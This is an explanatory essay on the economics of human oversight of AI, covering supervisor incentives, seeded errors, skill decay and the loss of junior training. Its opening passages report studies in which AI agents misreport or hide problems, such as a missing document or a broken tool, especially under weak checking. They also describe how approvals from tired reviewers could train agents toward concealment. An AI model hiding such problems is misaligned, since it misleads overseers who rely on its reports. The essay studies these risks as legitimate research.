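An alert supervisor can usually settle a doubt that the agent states, and she finds and rejects half of the reports that hide one. A tired supervisor sends back many reports that mention a problem and approves nearly all the others. If tired supervisors make 20% of the decisions, 68% of reports that state the doubt are approved, compared with 58% of those that omit it, so training on approvals favours honesty. If they make 70% of the decisions, the approval rates are 63% for reports that state the doubt and 78% for those that omit it, so training favours concealment. With these numbers, training starts to favour concealment when tired supervisors make more than 40% of the decisions.

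Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and report no case in which approvals from tired people made a deployed agent's reports worse. Researchers have only observed some parts of the loop separately. Users prefer agreeable models, and experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically. But nobody knows what share of the approvals that developers train on comes from tired people. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which would dilute the effect of both tired and careful human approvals.

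A shorter version of the loop needs no retraining. Xu and colleagues' tests included weak checking as one inducement to misreport, such as a system that confirms only that the attachments are complete and accepts the agent's word for the rest. When agents had to use tools and report the results, weak checking made all nine models misreport more often. A supervisor who lets an agent know that she won't look closely may therefore get a less honest report the same day. The tests don't show whether an agent would infer this from her habit of approving everything.

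Developers can also train agents to be more honest. OpenAI took specific measures against deception in GPT-5. Of the 11 models Guo and colleagues tested, only GPT-5 never concealed that a document it had to download did not exist. But when the file-reading tool was broken, GPT-5 concealed the problem in 62.5% of tasks, the same as the average for all the models.

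## Why does more reliable AI weaken the incentive to check?

If agents made fewer mistakes, their supervisors would have fewer to catch and less reason to look for them. Suppose the billing manager reviews 100 changes to her program. If ten contain errors, she will find errors often enough to keep reading carefully. If only one does, she has to read 99 correct changes to find it, and on most days she would do just as well by approving everything.

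Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. The pay needed to keep reviewers careful rises sharply as the AI improves, according to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research. A rational firm might therefore delay adopting a better AI, drop human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

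### Paying for correct results

Yin, Su and Li (2026) model the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An AI gives a wrong answer with probability *p*. A reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, and if the answer is wrong, she catches and corrects it with probability *q(e)*. In the simplest case *q(e) = e*, so an effort of 0.5 catches half of the errors. The burden of this effort on her is *e²/2*, so each extra bit of care adds more burden than the last. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses the error.

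If the firm pays her *R* for each correct output, her expected payoff is

*R·(1 − p + p·e) − e²/2*

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate *Rp* and her costs at the rate *e*. She does best where the two are equal, so she chooses *e = Rp*. She can't save her effort for the wrong answers because, as *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes in setting up a similar model, nobody can tell without effort which answers are wrong before reviewing them.

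The table shows what it costs to keep her effort at 0.5, in the same units as the cost of effort.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct output | Average pay if she never looks | Average pay at effort 0.5 | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.50 | 4.75 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.50 | 49.75 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.50 | 499.75 | 999,500 |

In every row, checking raises her average pay by only 0.25. The firm has to multiply the reward by ten from one row to the next to preserve that difference, and it pays nearly all of that money for answers that the AI got right without her.

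Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because most of the outputs the firm inspects contain no error for the reviewer to have missed. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other doesn't either, since two people who approve everything will nearly always agree. Yin and colleagues prove that if payment depends only on whether outputs are correct, the amount needed to sustain a given effort grows without bound as the error rate *p* approaches zero. With a fixed reward per correct output, it grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. The minimum they prove for more complicated payment rules rises much more slowly. If the reviewer doesn't mind risk, it rises with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so it only doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

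A firm can therefore save a lot by, for example, paying one bonus if a batch of 100 outputs is entirely correct, though this doesn't eliminate the problem. In the same model, with a 1% error rate, a bonus of about 82 sustains an effort of 0.5 and costs the firm an average of about 50 per batch, instead of about 50 per output. But a reviewer who works this hard still loses the bonus 39% of the time, and the firm has to find out whether all 100 outputs were right.

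The result also depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative. A reviewer on a fixed wage who lost 50 for every error she let through would try just as hard, and would lose only 0.25 per output on average. Employers can rarely dock pay like that, but blame or the fear of dismissal may have a similar effect. For the billing manager, who answers for wrong invoices, blame probably matters more than any bonus. But if the blame for each mistake stays the same while mistakes become rarer, she risks less by not checking.

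Errors are much cheaper to catch when people know where to expect them, a point Wharton includes in its lessons for managers. In the model, if an AI with a 1% error rate makes all its mistakes in one identifiable tenth of the work, the error rate there is 10%. A reward of 5 is then enough, and the firm pays it only on that tenth, so the average cost per output falls from 49.75 to less than 0.50.

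A firm could let the AI decide the cases it handles reliably and leave the rest to people. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that when a firm does this, also showing people the AI's predictions adds negligible benefit. People who don't see the AI's answer can't simply approve it, so their accuracy depends on their own work.

### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm make errors less rare by planting a known mistake in a share *r* of the items and paying the reviewer a bonus *b* for each one she corrects. She then expects to earn *r·b·e* in bonuses per item, so her best effort is *e = rb*, which doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate. If 5% of items contain a planted mistake and the bonus is 10, she chooses an effort of 0.5 whether the AI is wrong once in ten times or once in a million. The bonuses cost the firm an average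 of 0.25 per item.

As the AI improves, the reviewer puts in the same effort but catches fewer real errors. At a 1% error rate, the firm pays about 53 in bonuses for each real error she catches, and at 0.1% it pays about 526. Seeding makes careful review far cheaper than paying for accuracy does, but the firm still has to judge whether the remaining errors do enough harm to justify the cost.

Seeded errors also let a firm estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses. Suppose it plants 50 errors among 1,000 items, and the reviewer finds 25 of them along with five real ones. If the real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, she has probably missed about five. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 seeds, her true detection rate could easily be between 36% and 64%. Wiles and colleagues used planted errors to measure how well managers reviewed documents. To learn whether a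 reviewer lacks effort or skill, a firm could also raise the bonus for a month. If she then finds more seeds, she had been holding back effort, and if she doesn't, she may lack the skill.

This works only if she can't recognise a seed before checking it. Her effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely she thinks it is to be a seed. If she puts that chance at 4% instead of 5%, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can always recognise the seeds, she collects the bonuses for them and ignores everything else.

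Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make convincing seeded mistakes. A firm can alter the AI's output, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes unlike the AI's own. When the output is a number, a small change may fall within what a careful reviewer would reasonably accept, and a large one is obvious. The firm can also reuse real mistakes that a person corrected in the AI's earlier work. These look authentic, but the supply is limited and includes only mistakes that somebody caught. A reviewer could find most of them and still miss the kinds that nobody has caught. Newer versions of the AI may also make different mistakes.

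The effort needed to plant an error depends heavily on the work. Yin and colleagues discuss data labelling, where each item is short and changing one label creates an error. In the billing program, someone would have to remove the check that prevents double refunds, make sure the rest of the program still ran, and restore the check before release even if the manager hadn't noticed it was missing. That person would need to know billing about as well as the manager does. She also can't test herself with errors she planted, so if she works alone with her agents, the firm has to involve somebody else.

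Reviewers may resent being tested. In the model, the firm announces how often it plants errors and what it pays for catching them, and hides only which items contain them. Yin and colleagues ask firms that use the scheme to pay fairly, be open about their policies and respect reviewers' autonomy. Planted errors could also make reviewers trust the AI too little. If 5% of items contain planted errors and 1% contain real ones, the AI appears to be wrong six times as often as it is, and a reviewer may start to overrule it when it's right.

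Airport security software has long inserted images of guns and knives into X-rays of real bags, then told screeners whether they spotted them. This shows that planting false threats is practical in live work, but baggage is an unusually easy case because the same weapon images can be reused across many bags and the software can reveal a false threat within seconds. Airports also use the images mainly to train screeners and measure their performance, so the practice provides little evidence about whether a bonus for each planted error caught would make reviewers of AI work more careful.

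Yin and colleagues didn't test their scheme on people either. In simulations, it cut the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by roughly 80% with survey data and 70% with protein data, but the simulations assumed that reviewers respond to bonuses. The scheme still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers made only a quarter to three quarters of the predicted effort, so it can probably tolerate small mistakes in the model. But real reviewers may not respond to bonuses in this way at all.

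### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

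Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, or gave them no AI. He told recruiters how accurate their AI was. They practiced on 12 applications with feedback, using the AI for eight. The table shows results for the other 32 applications, adjusted for differences between recruiters and excluding 19 people who failed an attention check.

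| AI assistance | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which fits the theory. But recruiters with the 85% AI weren't significantly faster than those with no AI, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they clicked to open parts of an application. The weaker AI seems to have made people think for longer, perhaps because they had to work out when to trust it. The evidence that the better AI made people careless is much weaker.

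The extra time didn't clearly lead to better decisions either, since the one-point difference in correct decisions between these two groups could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the weaker AI were more accurate, but that conclusion rests on a ten-point score that also includes how confident they were in each decision, and even on that score the evidence is borderline (*p* of about 0.05).

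The recruiters who had the 85% AI rejected about a quarter of its advice and were right only 74% of the time. Copying it every time would have made them right about 85% of the time, so they must have overruled it wrongly more often than they corrected it. In Dell'Acqua's model, a person who makes the effort always reaches the right answer, which is why less effort does so much damage there. But the recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. With reviewers like these, the firm would have made better choices if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

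The experiment therefore only weakly supports the contracting paradox. It shows that people spend their time differently depending on how good they believe the AI is. But even the 85%-accurate AI was wrong about one time in seven, and the paradox is most severe when errors are very rare.

### Who stops checking first

Reviewers are all alike in Yin and colleagues' model, but workers in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) differ in how well they spot errors and how easily they do the task themselves. Each worker can do the task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. Workers who are good at spotting errors check because they get more from each minute of checking, while for those who are bad at it, checking may not be worth any effort.

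In this model, a better AI can lead to worse work. In an example based on the paper's illustrative figures, a worker gains 8 if a task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. Working by herself, she succeeds 75% of the time and spends effort she values at 1.7. She is too poor at spotting errors for checking the AI's work to be worthwhile. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, delegating would save her the 1.7 but lower her expected reward by 2.1, so she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 65%, delegating lowers her expected reward by only 1.4, so she delegates the task without checking. The improvement in the AI therefore reduces the firm's success rate from 75% to 65%.

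The worker stops checking because she has less to lose from a failure than the firm does, not because she is lazy or has misjudged the AI. She also stops all at once, because in the basic model a worker gains nothing by delegating halfway. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a similar jump, in which people make a full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold and then suddenly cut back. A firm might see years of careful checking and have little warning before it stops.

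Huang and colleagues use one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays to show how to fit their model to data. The clinician working alone fully matched the experts on 17 cases, and the AI alone did so on 14. With the AI, the clinician fully matched them on 15 and took about a third less time. The model predicts this pattern for a poor verifier, but a difference of two cases for one person is no evidence that the pattern is common.

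Lost skill makes the incentive problem worse. Suppose a supervisor in Yin and colleagues' model has lost half her ability to spot errors, so the same effort catches half as many. Because effort now earns her half as much, she also makes half the effort, and her detection rate falls from 50% to 12.5%. Seeded errors don't prevent this, since she finds fewer of those too. To get back to 50%, the firm would have to quadruple the bonus and she would have to work at full effort, so training might be cheaper.

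Huang and colleagues also model paying workers for checking that the firm can observe, and find that more workers check. In practice, a firm can see that a worker opened a file or spent ten minutes on it, but not whether she was thinking about the double refund.

### Do people check only because they are paid?

The recruiters with the perfect AI are good evidence that people don't always try to earn the most money for the least effort. Dell'Acqua had told them that the AI's advice was right more than 99% of the time, and they had seen it work in practice rounds. Copying it at once would have earned them the largest bonus with the least effort. Instead, they spent about as long on each application as people with no AI and rejected about 15% of its advice, which cost them money. They may have enjoyed using their own judgment, or felt that clients expected them to do some of the work themselves.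 They were also paid for the hour, so hurrying gained them little.

Radiologists have shown a similar reluctance to rely on AI. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which Alex Moehring and his collaborators gave hundreds of radiologists an AI that was better than about three quarters of their profession. On average, they performed about as well with it as without it, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own. This is the opposite of the free-riding in the contracting paradox. Pay doesn't explain this result very well, nor does it explain the mammography experiment described earlier, in which other radiologists followed wrong advice far too often.

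Whether conscience can replace pay depends on what a supervisor cares about. If the billing manager wants customers to get correct bills, her concern works like a larger *R*. It is still multiplied by *p*, so its effect fades as errors become rare. But if she takes pride in reading every change properly, she values the effort itself. Adding a fixed value *m* for each unit of effort to the model gives *e = Rp + m*, so her effort never falls below *m*, even if the AI makes almost no errors. A firm that praises people only for the errors they catch encourages the first motive, which weakens as the AI improves.

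People may also be motivated to check by having control over the decision. In the model in Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, a firm that wants people to put effort into learning about a choice is more likely to let them make it, and to invest less in the AI's reliability. Susan Athey explains in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* that a firm may want to leave people in charge even when the AI would decide better, because being in charge makes them pay attention. Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that subordinates show more initiative when their superior is less likely to overrule them. By this reasoning, the billing manager would have little reason to read changes that she always ends up approving.

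Motivation also has limits because, as Bainbridge points out, attention fades when little happens. A bonus may persuade a reviewer to start reading carefully without enabling her to continue all afternoon. Seeded errors might help her stay attentive, regardless of any bonus, because they give her something to find.

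## Will firms keep and renew the expertise that checking needs?

A supervisor can catch only the errors she recognises, however strong her incentive to check. Her firm partly determines whether she will still recognise them in five years, because it decides how much work people do themselves, how much training they get, and whether anyone else is learning to do her job. Maintaining expertise in these ways costs money now and may pay off much later or never. In several economists' models of this decision, a firm can let its expertise decline even when nobody is careless or short-sighted.

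### Measuring how well people detect errors

Gan and Gan model a firm whose staff review changes to its software with the help of an automated checker that scans for faults. To work out how much skill the firm will keep, they need a measure of skill that counts both the share of errors a reviewer catches and her false alarms, the correct changes she rejects. If it counted only the errors caught, a reviewer who rejected everything would score perfectly.

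The sensitivity index, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two. Suppose that each change arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Her suspicion of correct changes varies around one average, and her suspicion of faulty ones around a higher average, both in the shape of a bell curve. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is *d′*. If it is 0, she can't tell good work from bad. To calculate it, convert her hit rate (the share of errors she catches) and her false-alarm rate into normal scores, and subtract:

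*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The normal score *z* of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area below it. For 50% it is 0, and for 5% it is −1.645. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct changes therefore has a *d′* of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. If she becomes more suspicious, she might catch 79% of the errors but reject 20% of the correct changes. Her *d′* is still 1.645, because she is no better at telling errors from correct changes.

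### Why a good checker makes skill less valuable

In the model, the reviewer and the checker use independent evidence, so their squared *d′* values add. Gan and Gan measure skill as squared *d′*. A person without training for the task starts at 0.25, which is enough to catch about 13% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate. Practice and training raise this value. The table, calculated from their formula at the same false-alarm rate, shows how much raising a reviewer's trained skill from 2 to 3 helps.

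| Checker | Errors caught with skill of 2 | Errors caught with skill of 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 56% | 12 points |
| Weak (adds 2.25) | 68% | 76% | 7.5 points |
| Strong (adds 16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

With the strong checker, the extra skill helps catch almost no additional errors. A firm that pays for practice only while it is worth the cost will therefore pay for less of it when the checker is better. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it.

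The result depends on the model's assumptions. Some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, and these could make skill more valuable. Even within the model, the effect can reverse if the firm requires a false-alarm rate below about 2.3% and the reviewer and checker together still catch fewer than half of the errors. Both conditions are unlikely to hold for an employer with a good checker.

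### When the checker stops working

A firm discovers how much skill it has kept when its checker becomes unavailable or when the work changes so much that the checker no longer covers it. Gan and Gan simulated three firms that differ only in the quality of their checkers. In each period, a firm chooses how much training to buy and how much routine work its staff will do by hand, which is slower but gives them practice. Staff lose 15% of their trained skill per period. A working checker has a 3% chance of failing in the next period, and a failure lasts about eight periods on average. Each firm bears the full cost of the errors it misses.

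The table shows what happens when the checker fails after a long period without trouble. As before, reviewers reject 5% of correct changes.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 1 period later | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
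| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model whose inputs Gan and Gan chose for illustration. Nobody has observed a firm's unaided detection fall to 21.5%. The table also compares firms with different checkers after each has used its checker for a long time. A firm that bought the strongest checker last month would still have most of its old skill.

The firm with the strongest checker has let its staff's unaided detection fall most of the way to the 13% that untrained people would manage. When the checker fails, the firm recovers quite quickly because it starts rebuilding skill immediately. After ten periods it is only about six points behind the firm with the weakest checker. How much harm it suffers in the meantime depends on whether a period is a week or a year, which the model does not specify.

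The strongest checker is still a good choice by most standards. Over a long simulation that includes checker failures, the firm using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the firm using the weakest. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% and the other firm misses 23.0%. A firm that cares about its average miss rate is better off with the strongest checker. But the average can mislead if errors are more common during failures, for example because the same system change disabled the checker and introduced the errors. It is even more misleading if an attacker can choose when to strike.

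A firm or regulator could instead set a minimum, such as catching at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, this adds nothing to the costs of the two firms with weaker checkers, which already keep enough skill, but adds about 15% to the costs of the firm with the strongest checker. That firm could also flag more changes during a failure. If it accepted false alarms on 20% of correct changes instead of 5%, it would catch 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%, with no extra skill, but it would have to delay or recheck many more correct changes.

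### How much skill to hold in reserve

In the simulation, new training helps from the following period. Real training often takes longer, and a firm that starts it after a failure has to get through the first decisions with whatever skill it already has. Gan and Gan work out the necessary reserve in a separate example. Suppose the firm needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill per period, and starts training that takes four periods to have any effect. If it has exactly 1 when the checker fails, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods. To have 1 left at the last of these, it must start with

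*1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372*

Suppose a firm must catch half of all errors without its checker, at the earlier 5% false-alarm rate. With the full reserve, its staff can catch about 60% when the failure begins and still catch half three periods later. If they can catch only half at the start, they will catch about 41% after three periods.

The reserve grows quickly as training time increases. If training took twelve periods, the firm would need about 3.2 times the required skill. It would need less if trainees were already due to finish. It would also need less if staff regained skill by checking by hand during the failure, but the example assumes they don't.

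The usual measure of a checker's reliability is the share of time it works, but a firm also needs to know how long failures last to decide how much skill to keep in reserve. Two checkers might each be down 20% of the time, one in brief random failures and the other in long ones. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when failures are long, a first unit of skill is worth more than twice as much once a failure has begun as it was while the checker worked. The firm therefore has most reason to train people after a failure begins, when it is too late for them to help with the first decisions.

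### Skill that matters only when the AI fails

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that keeps human skill only as a backup. The AI does the work better than the employee, so involving her lowers output today. The firm may still involve her, because she learns from the work and will have to do the whole job when the AI fails.

They separate two kinds of progress in AI. Capability is the quality of the AI's output when it works, and reliability is how often it works. For a single firm whose workers can't leave, only future reliability affects how much skill it wants to preserve. If the AI will fail in 10% of cases next year, extra skill will be useful in those cases, however good the AI's output is in the rest. The firm therefore has reason to cut back on practice if the AI will become more reliable, but not if it will only become more capable.

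Gan and Gan reach a different result because their reviewer also catches errors while the checker is working. In their model, the firm keeps less skill if the checker finds more faults when it works, even if it fails as often as before. Which model applies depends on the job. Singh and colleagues mention the remote specialists who guide Waymo's driverless cars when the road is ambiguous. These specialists contribute little to a ride until the car requests help. The billing manager's situation is closer to Gan and Gan's model, because her knowledge of payments is useful every day and lets her notice a double refund that the tests missed.

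Singh and colleagues' model also illustrates Bainbridge's point that people need the most extra practice when automation rarely fails. With the learning and forgetting rates in one of the paper's examples, a worker has to be involved in 57% of the work to keep her skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. But a firm has less reason to pay for that practice when the AI rarely fails.

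### When other people bear the harm

Unlike the firms in Gan and Gan's table, many real firms don't pay for all the damage that their errors cause. A customer whom the billing program overcharges by 67 cents will probably never notice, so the company won't have to refund the money or apologise.

With the middle checker, a firm that bears all the harm keeps a trained skill of 2.46 and catches half of the errors when the checker first fails. A firm that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 and catches 23% of the errors. A firm that bears less than about 3.4% of the harm never invests in skill, even during a failure.

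Stricter liability would help only up to a point. If the law made the second firm pay for all the harm, that firm would behave like the first and still miss half of the errors at the start of a failure. For better protection, Gan and Gan's analysis supports directly requiring a minimum level of detection.

A firm may also hesitate to pay for training because employees can take their skills elsewhere. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that competitive firms won't pay for general training, since a trained worker can demand her full value from any employer. In a model by Singh and colleagues, the chance to leave can also make firms invest more in skill. Workers want jobs that build skill, so a firm that can't offer higher pay than its rivals can attract people by giving them more of the work to do. This appeals most to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because extra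 skill raises their future wages most. So a firm that would otherwise have given its weakest workers the most practice may give it to stronger ones instead. If workers care little about what a job will teach them, Becker's argument holds, and the firm invests less than it would if nobody could leave. Singh and colleagues present no data on which of these outcomes is more common.

### The missing junior loop

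Even a firm that keeps its current staff's skills in use will eventually lose those staff. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI will interrupt the supply of replacements. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Beginners in many professions learn by doing routine tasks, and firms have good reason to give those tasks to AI. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "missing junior loop".

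They describe the stock of human expertise, *S*, with an equation. With simpler letters, it is

*change in S = δ·E^γ·(W + σ·P)^(1 − γ) − d·S*

Here *E* is time spent studying, *W* is time spent on routine work, and *P* is time spent on simulated practice. The number *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the simulation resembles real work. If *σ* is 0.5, people need two hours of simulation to replace each lost hour of work. The number *γ*, also between 0 and 1, measures how much the field depends on theory. The overall speed of learning is set by *δ*, and *d* is the rate at which expertise disappears.

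If AI takes over 80% of the routine work and nobody adds simulated practice, expertise eventually falls by about two thirds in a practical field (*γ* = 0.3) and by just over a quarter in a theoretical one (*γ* = 0.8). People in the practical field would need to study about 43 times as much to make up for the lost work. If practice stops completely, expertise eventually disappears, however much people study.

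These results follow from the form of the equation, which Catalini and colleagues assume and do not estimate. The equation leaves out anything people might learn from directing and checking AI, an omission that is especially important for supervisors. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the few programmers who had the assistant write their code and then questioned it about the code did well on the quiz. If beginners can learn a trade partly by checking an agent's work closely, the loss of expertise will be smaller than the equation implies, though it may be about right if they mostly just approve the work.

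### The codifier's curse

Catalini and colleagues think AI will also devalue the expertise people already have. When an expert corrects an AI's work, her employer can record the correction and use it to train the next version. In their model, the knowledge available to AI grows through ordinary research and in proportion to the time experts spend on judgment and checking. They call this the "codifier's curse", because the experts help automate their own jobs.

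Suppose the billing manager notices the double refund and writes a comment explaining that phones sometimes resend a request. The company adds her comment to its training data, and the next agent handles repeated requests correctly. The program is now safer, but the company needs her a little less. Refusing to explain would not protect her for long, because another expert would accept the pay to do it. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which experts as a group would do better by holding back, but each gains by cooperating with the firm.

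This isn't necessarily bad for oversight, because if agents really have learned not to refund customers twice, the manager no longer needs to catch that mistake. The danger is that the firm treats its records as a complete copy of what she knows and sees no reason to train a successor, even though the records contain only problems that somebody recognised. A successor who never learned the trade might also be unable to tell whether the agent had learned the general rule or just how to handle the recorded cases. How fast expertise passes into software this way is an open question, and the model includes it only as an unspecified rate.

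### When does apprenticeship still pay?

One reason firms have long trained beginners, despite Becker's argument, is that beginners' work covers the cost of training them. Luis Garicano's Silicon Continent post *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of law firms, which can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has much less to offer in return for training.

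But AI may also make trained lawyers more productive, which makes training more valuable. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, compare the two effects with a ratio. In one version of the paper, the ratio is the value of a fully trained person working with AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. In another, the divisor is the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, which should be nearly the same. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.718, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

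For example, suppose AI alone does legal work worth $60,000 a year and a trained associate using it produces $240,000. The ratio is 4, so apprenticeship is safe. If AI alone improves to $120,000 and the associate to $300,000, the ratio falls to 2.5, and apprenticeship is no longer guaranteed to be safe even though the associate produces more than before.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. The trainee has no savings and works unpaid, and teaching her takes no time. She can leave at any time and earn the full value of what she knows, so the firm must hold back some knowledge to keep her. If it teaches her slowly, she works for it longer but produces less at first. The firm earns the most by teaching her enough on the first day to produce 1/*e*, or about 37%, of a trained person's output, and spreading the rest over a fixed period. AI that can do less than 37% of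 what a trained person does therefore replaces only a stage the firm would have skipped anyway.

If AI can do more than that, the firm has to start her at a higher level and has less left to sell her. The table shows the result when both sides discount the future at 20% a year and AI doesn't change what a trained person can produce.

| AI's output alone, as a share of a trained person's | Length of training | Firm's gain, in years of a trained person's output |
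|---|---|---|
| Up to 37% | 5.0 years | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.5 years | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.1 years | 0.9 |
| 95% | 0.3 years | 0.2 |

Crossing the threshold does little harm at first, because the firm's gain hardly changes when AI reaches half of a trained person's output. The gain shrinks quickly after that. If taking on a trainee costs the firm as much as a trained person produces in a year, the firm still hires trainees when AI reaches 50% of a trained person's output but has stopped by 80%. The shorter training is also less attractive than it looks, because real beginners can't learn most of a profession on their first day.

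In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo suggests several ways to save apprenticeships that are no longer profitable. Trainees could agree to accept lower wages for some years after training, governments could subsidise training, or universities could teach students enough to be worth more than AI from the start. The first option is expensive for trainees and the second for governments, and he prefers the third. It would move early training from firms to universities, so it would work best in fields where people can learn a lot without doing the job. In a practical field like the one Catalini and colleagues describe in their equation, graduates would still lack experience.

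### What has happened to young workers' jobs

If firms are training fewer beginners, the number of young people in the affected occupations should be falling. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this decline in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. They followed a fixed group of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect.

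From the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. The researchers found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

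Several details fit the missing junior loop. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more leaving or losing their jobs. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice.

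This evidence does not prove that AI caused the gap. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. Their explanation is plausible because when borrowing becomes expensive, firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and the people they would have hired are mostly young. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they account for occupations' exposure to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work.

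Other objections are harder to answer. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education that occupations require. That could mean something else has hurt graduate jobs, or that AI is best at the work graduates do. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, although the exposed group was roughly back to its earlier position by November 2022. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other studies have found similar falls in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November that year, so it can't explain any earlier fall.

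The size of the gap is also uncertain. It is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and the ADP sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. Estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring help to separate firms that replaced beginners from firms that were cutting back on everyone. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that these estimates point in the same direction but depend more than before on the method of calculation. There is fairly good evidence that young people are losing ground in exposed occupations, but much weaker evidence that AI is responsible, and of how much of the loss it caused.

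### Hiring beginners without training experts

Even perfect employment figures would show only how many beginners firms employ, and a firm can hire plenty of beginners without producing experts. In Morantz (2026), *When AI Agents Are Too Smart for Our Own Good*, the economist Christopher Cotton describes an ambitious young employee whose firm judges her by how many briefs or analyses she completes. If she works problems out for herself, she falls behind less capable colleagues who let AI do it. She may therefore rely heavily on AI even though she would rather learn, and her employer won't be able to tell from her good results how little she understands. This is Cotton's argument, not a finding, but it fits the experiments in which people did better work with AI without becoming any better at it themselves.

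Whom beginners learn from also matters. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an economy in which technology moves novices from some experts to others. The next generation can then inherit different expertise even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. If the billing company hires as many juniors as before but puts them all in sales, none of them will learn why repeated requests cause double refunds.

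A firm can keep some work for its beginners. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) calls this "frontier apprenticeship", in which juniors work without AI on some of the tasks it doesn't cover, and the firm accepts lower quality for now. Firms have little immediate reason to do this, because a shortage of experts develops slowly. Suppose a profession where careers last 40 years permanently cuts its yearly intake by 20%. After ten years, it has only 5% fewer members, and the whole shortage is among people with no more than ten years' experience. The shortage then moves up through the profession as they age.

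## Which methods keep a supervisor informed?

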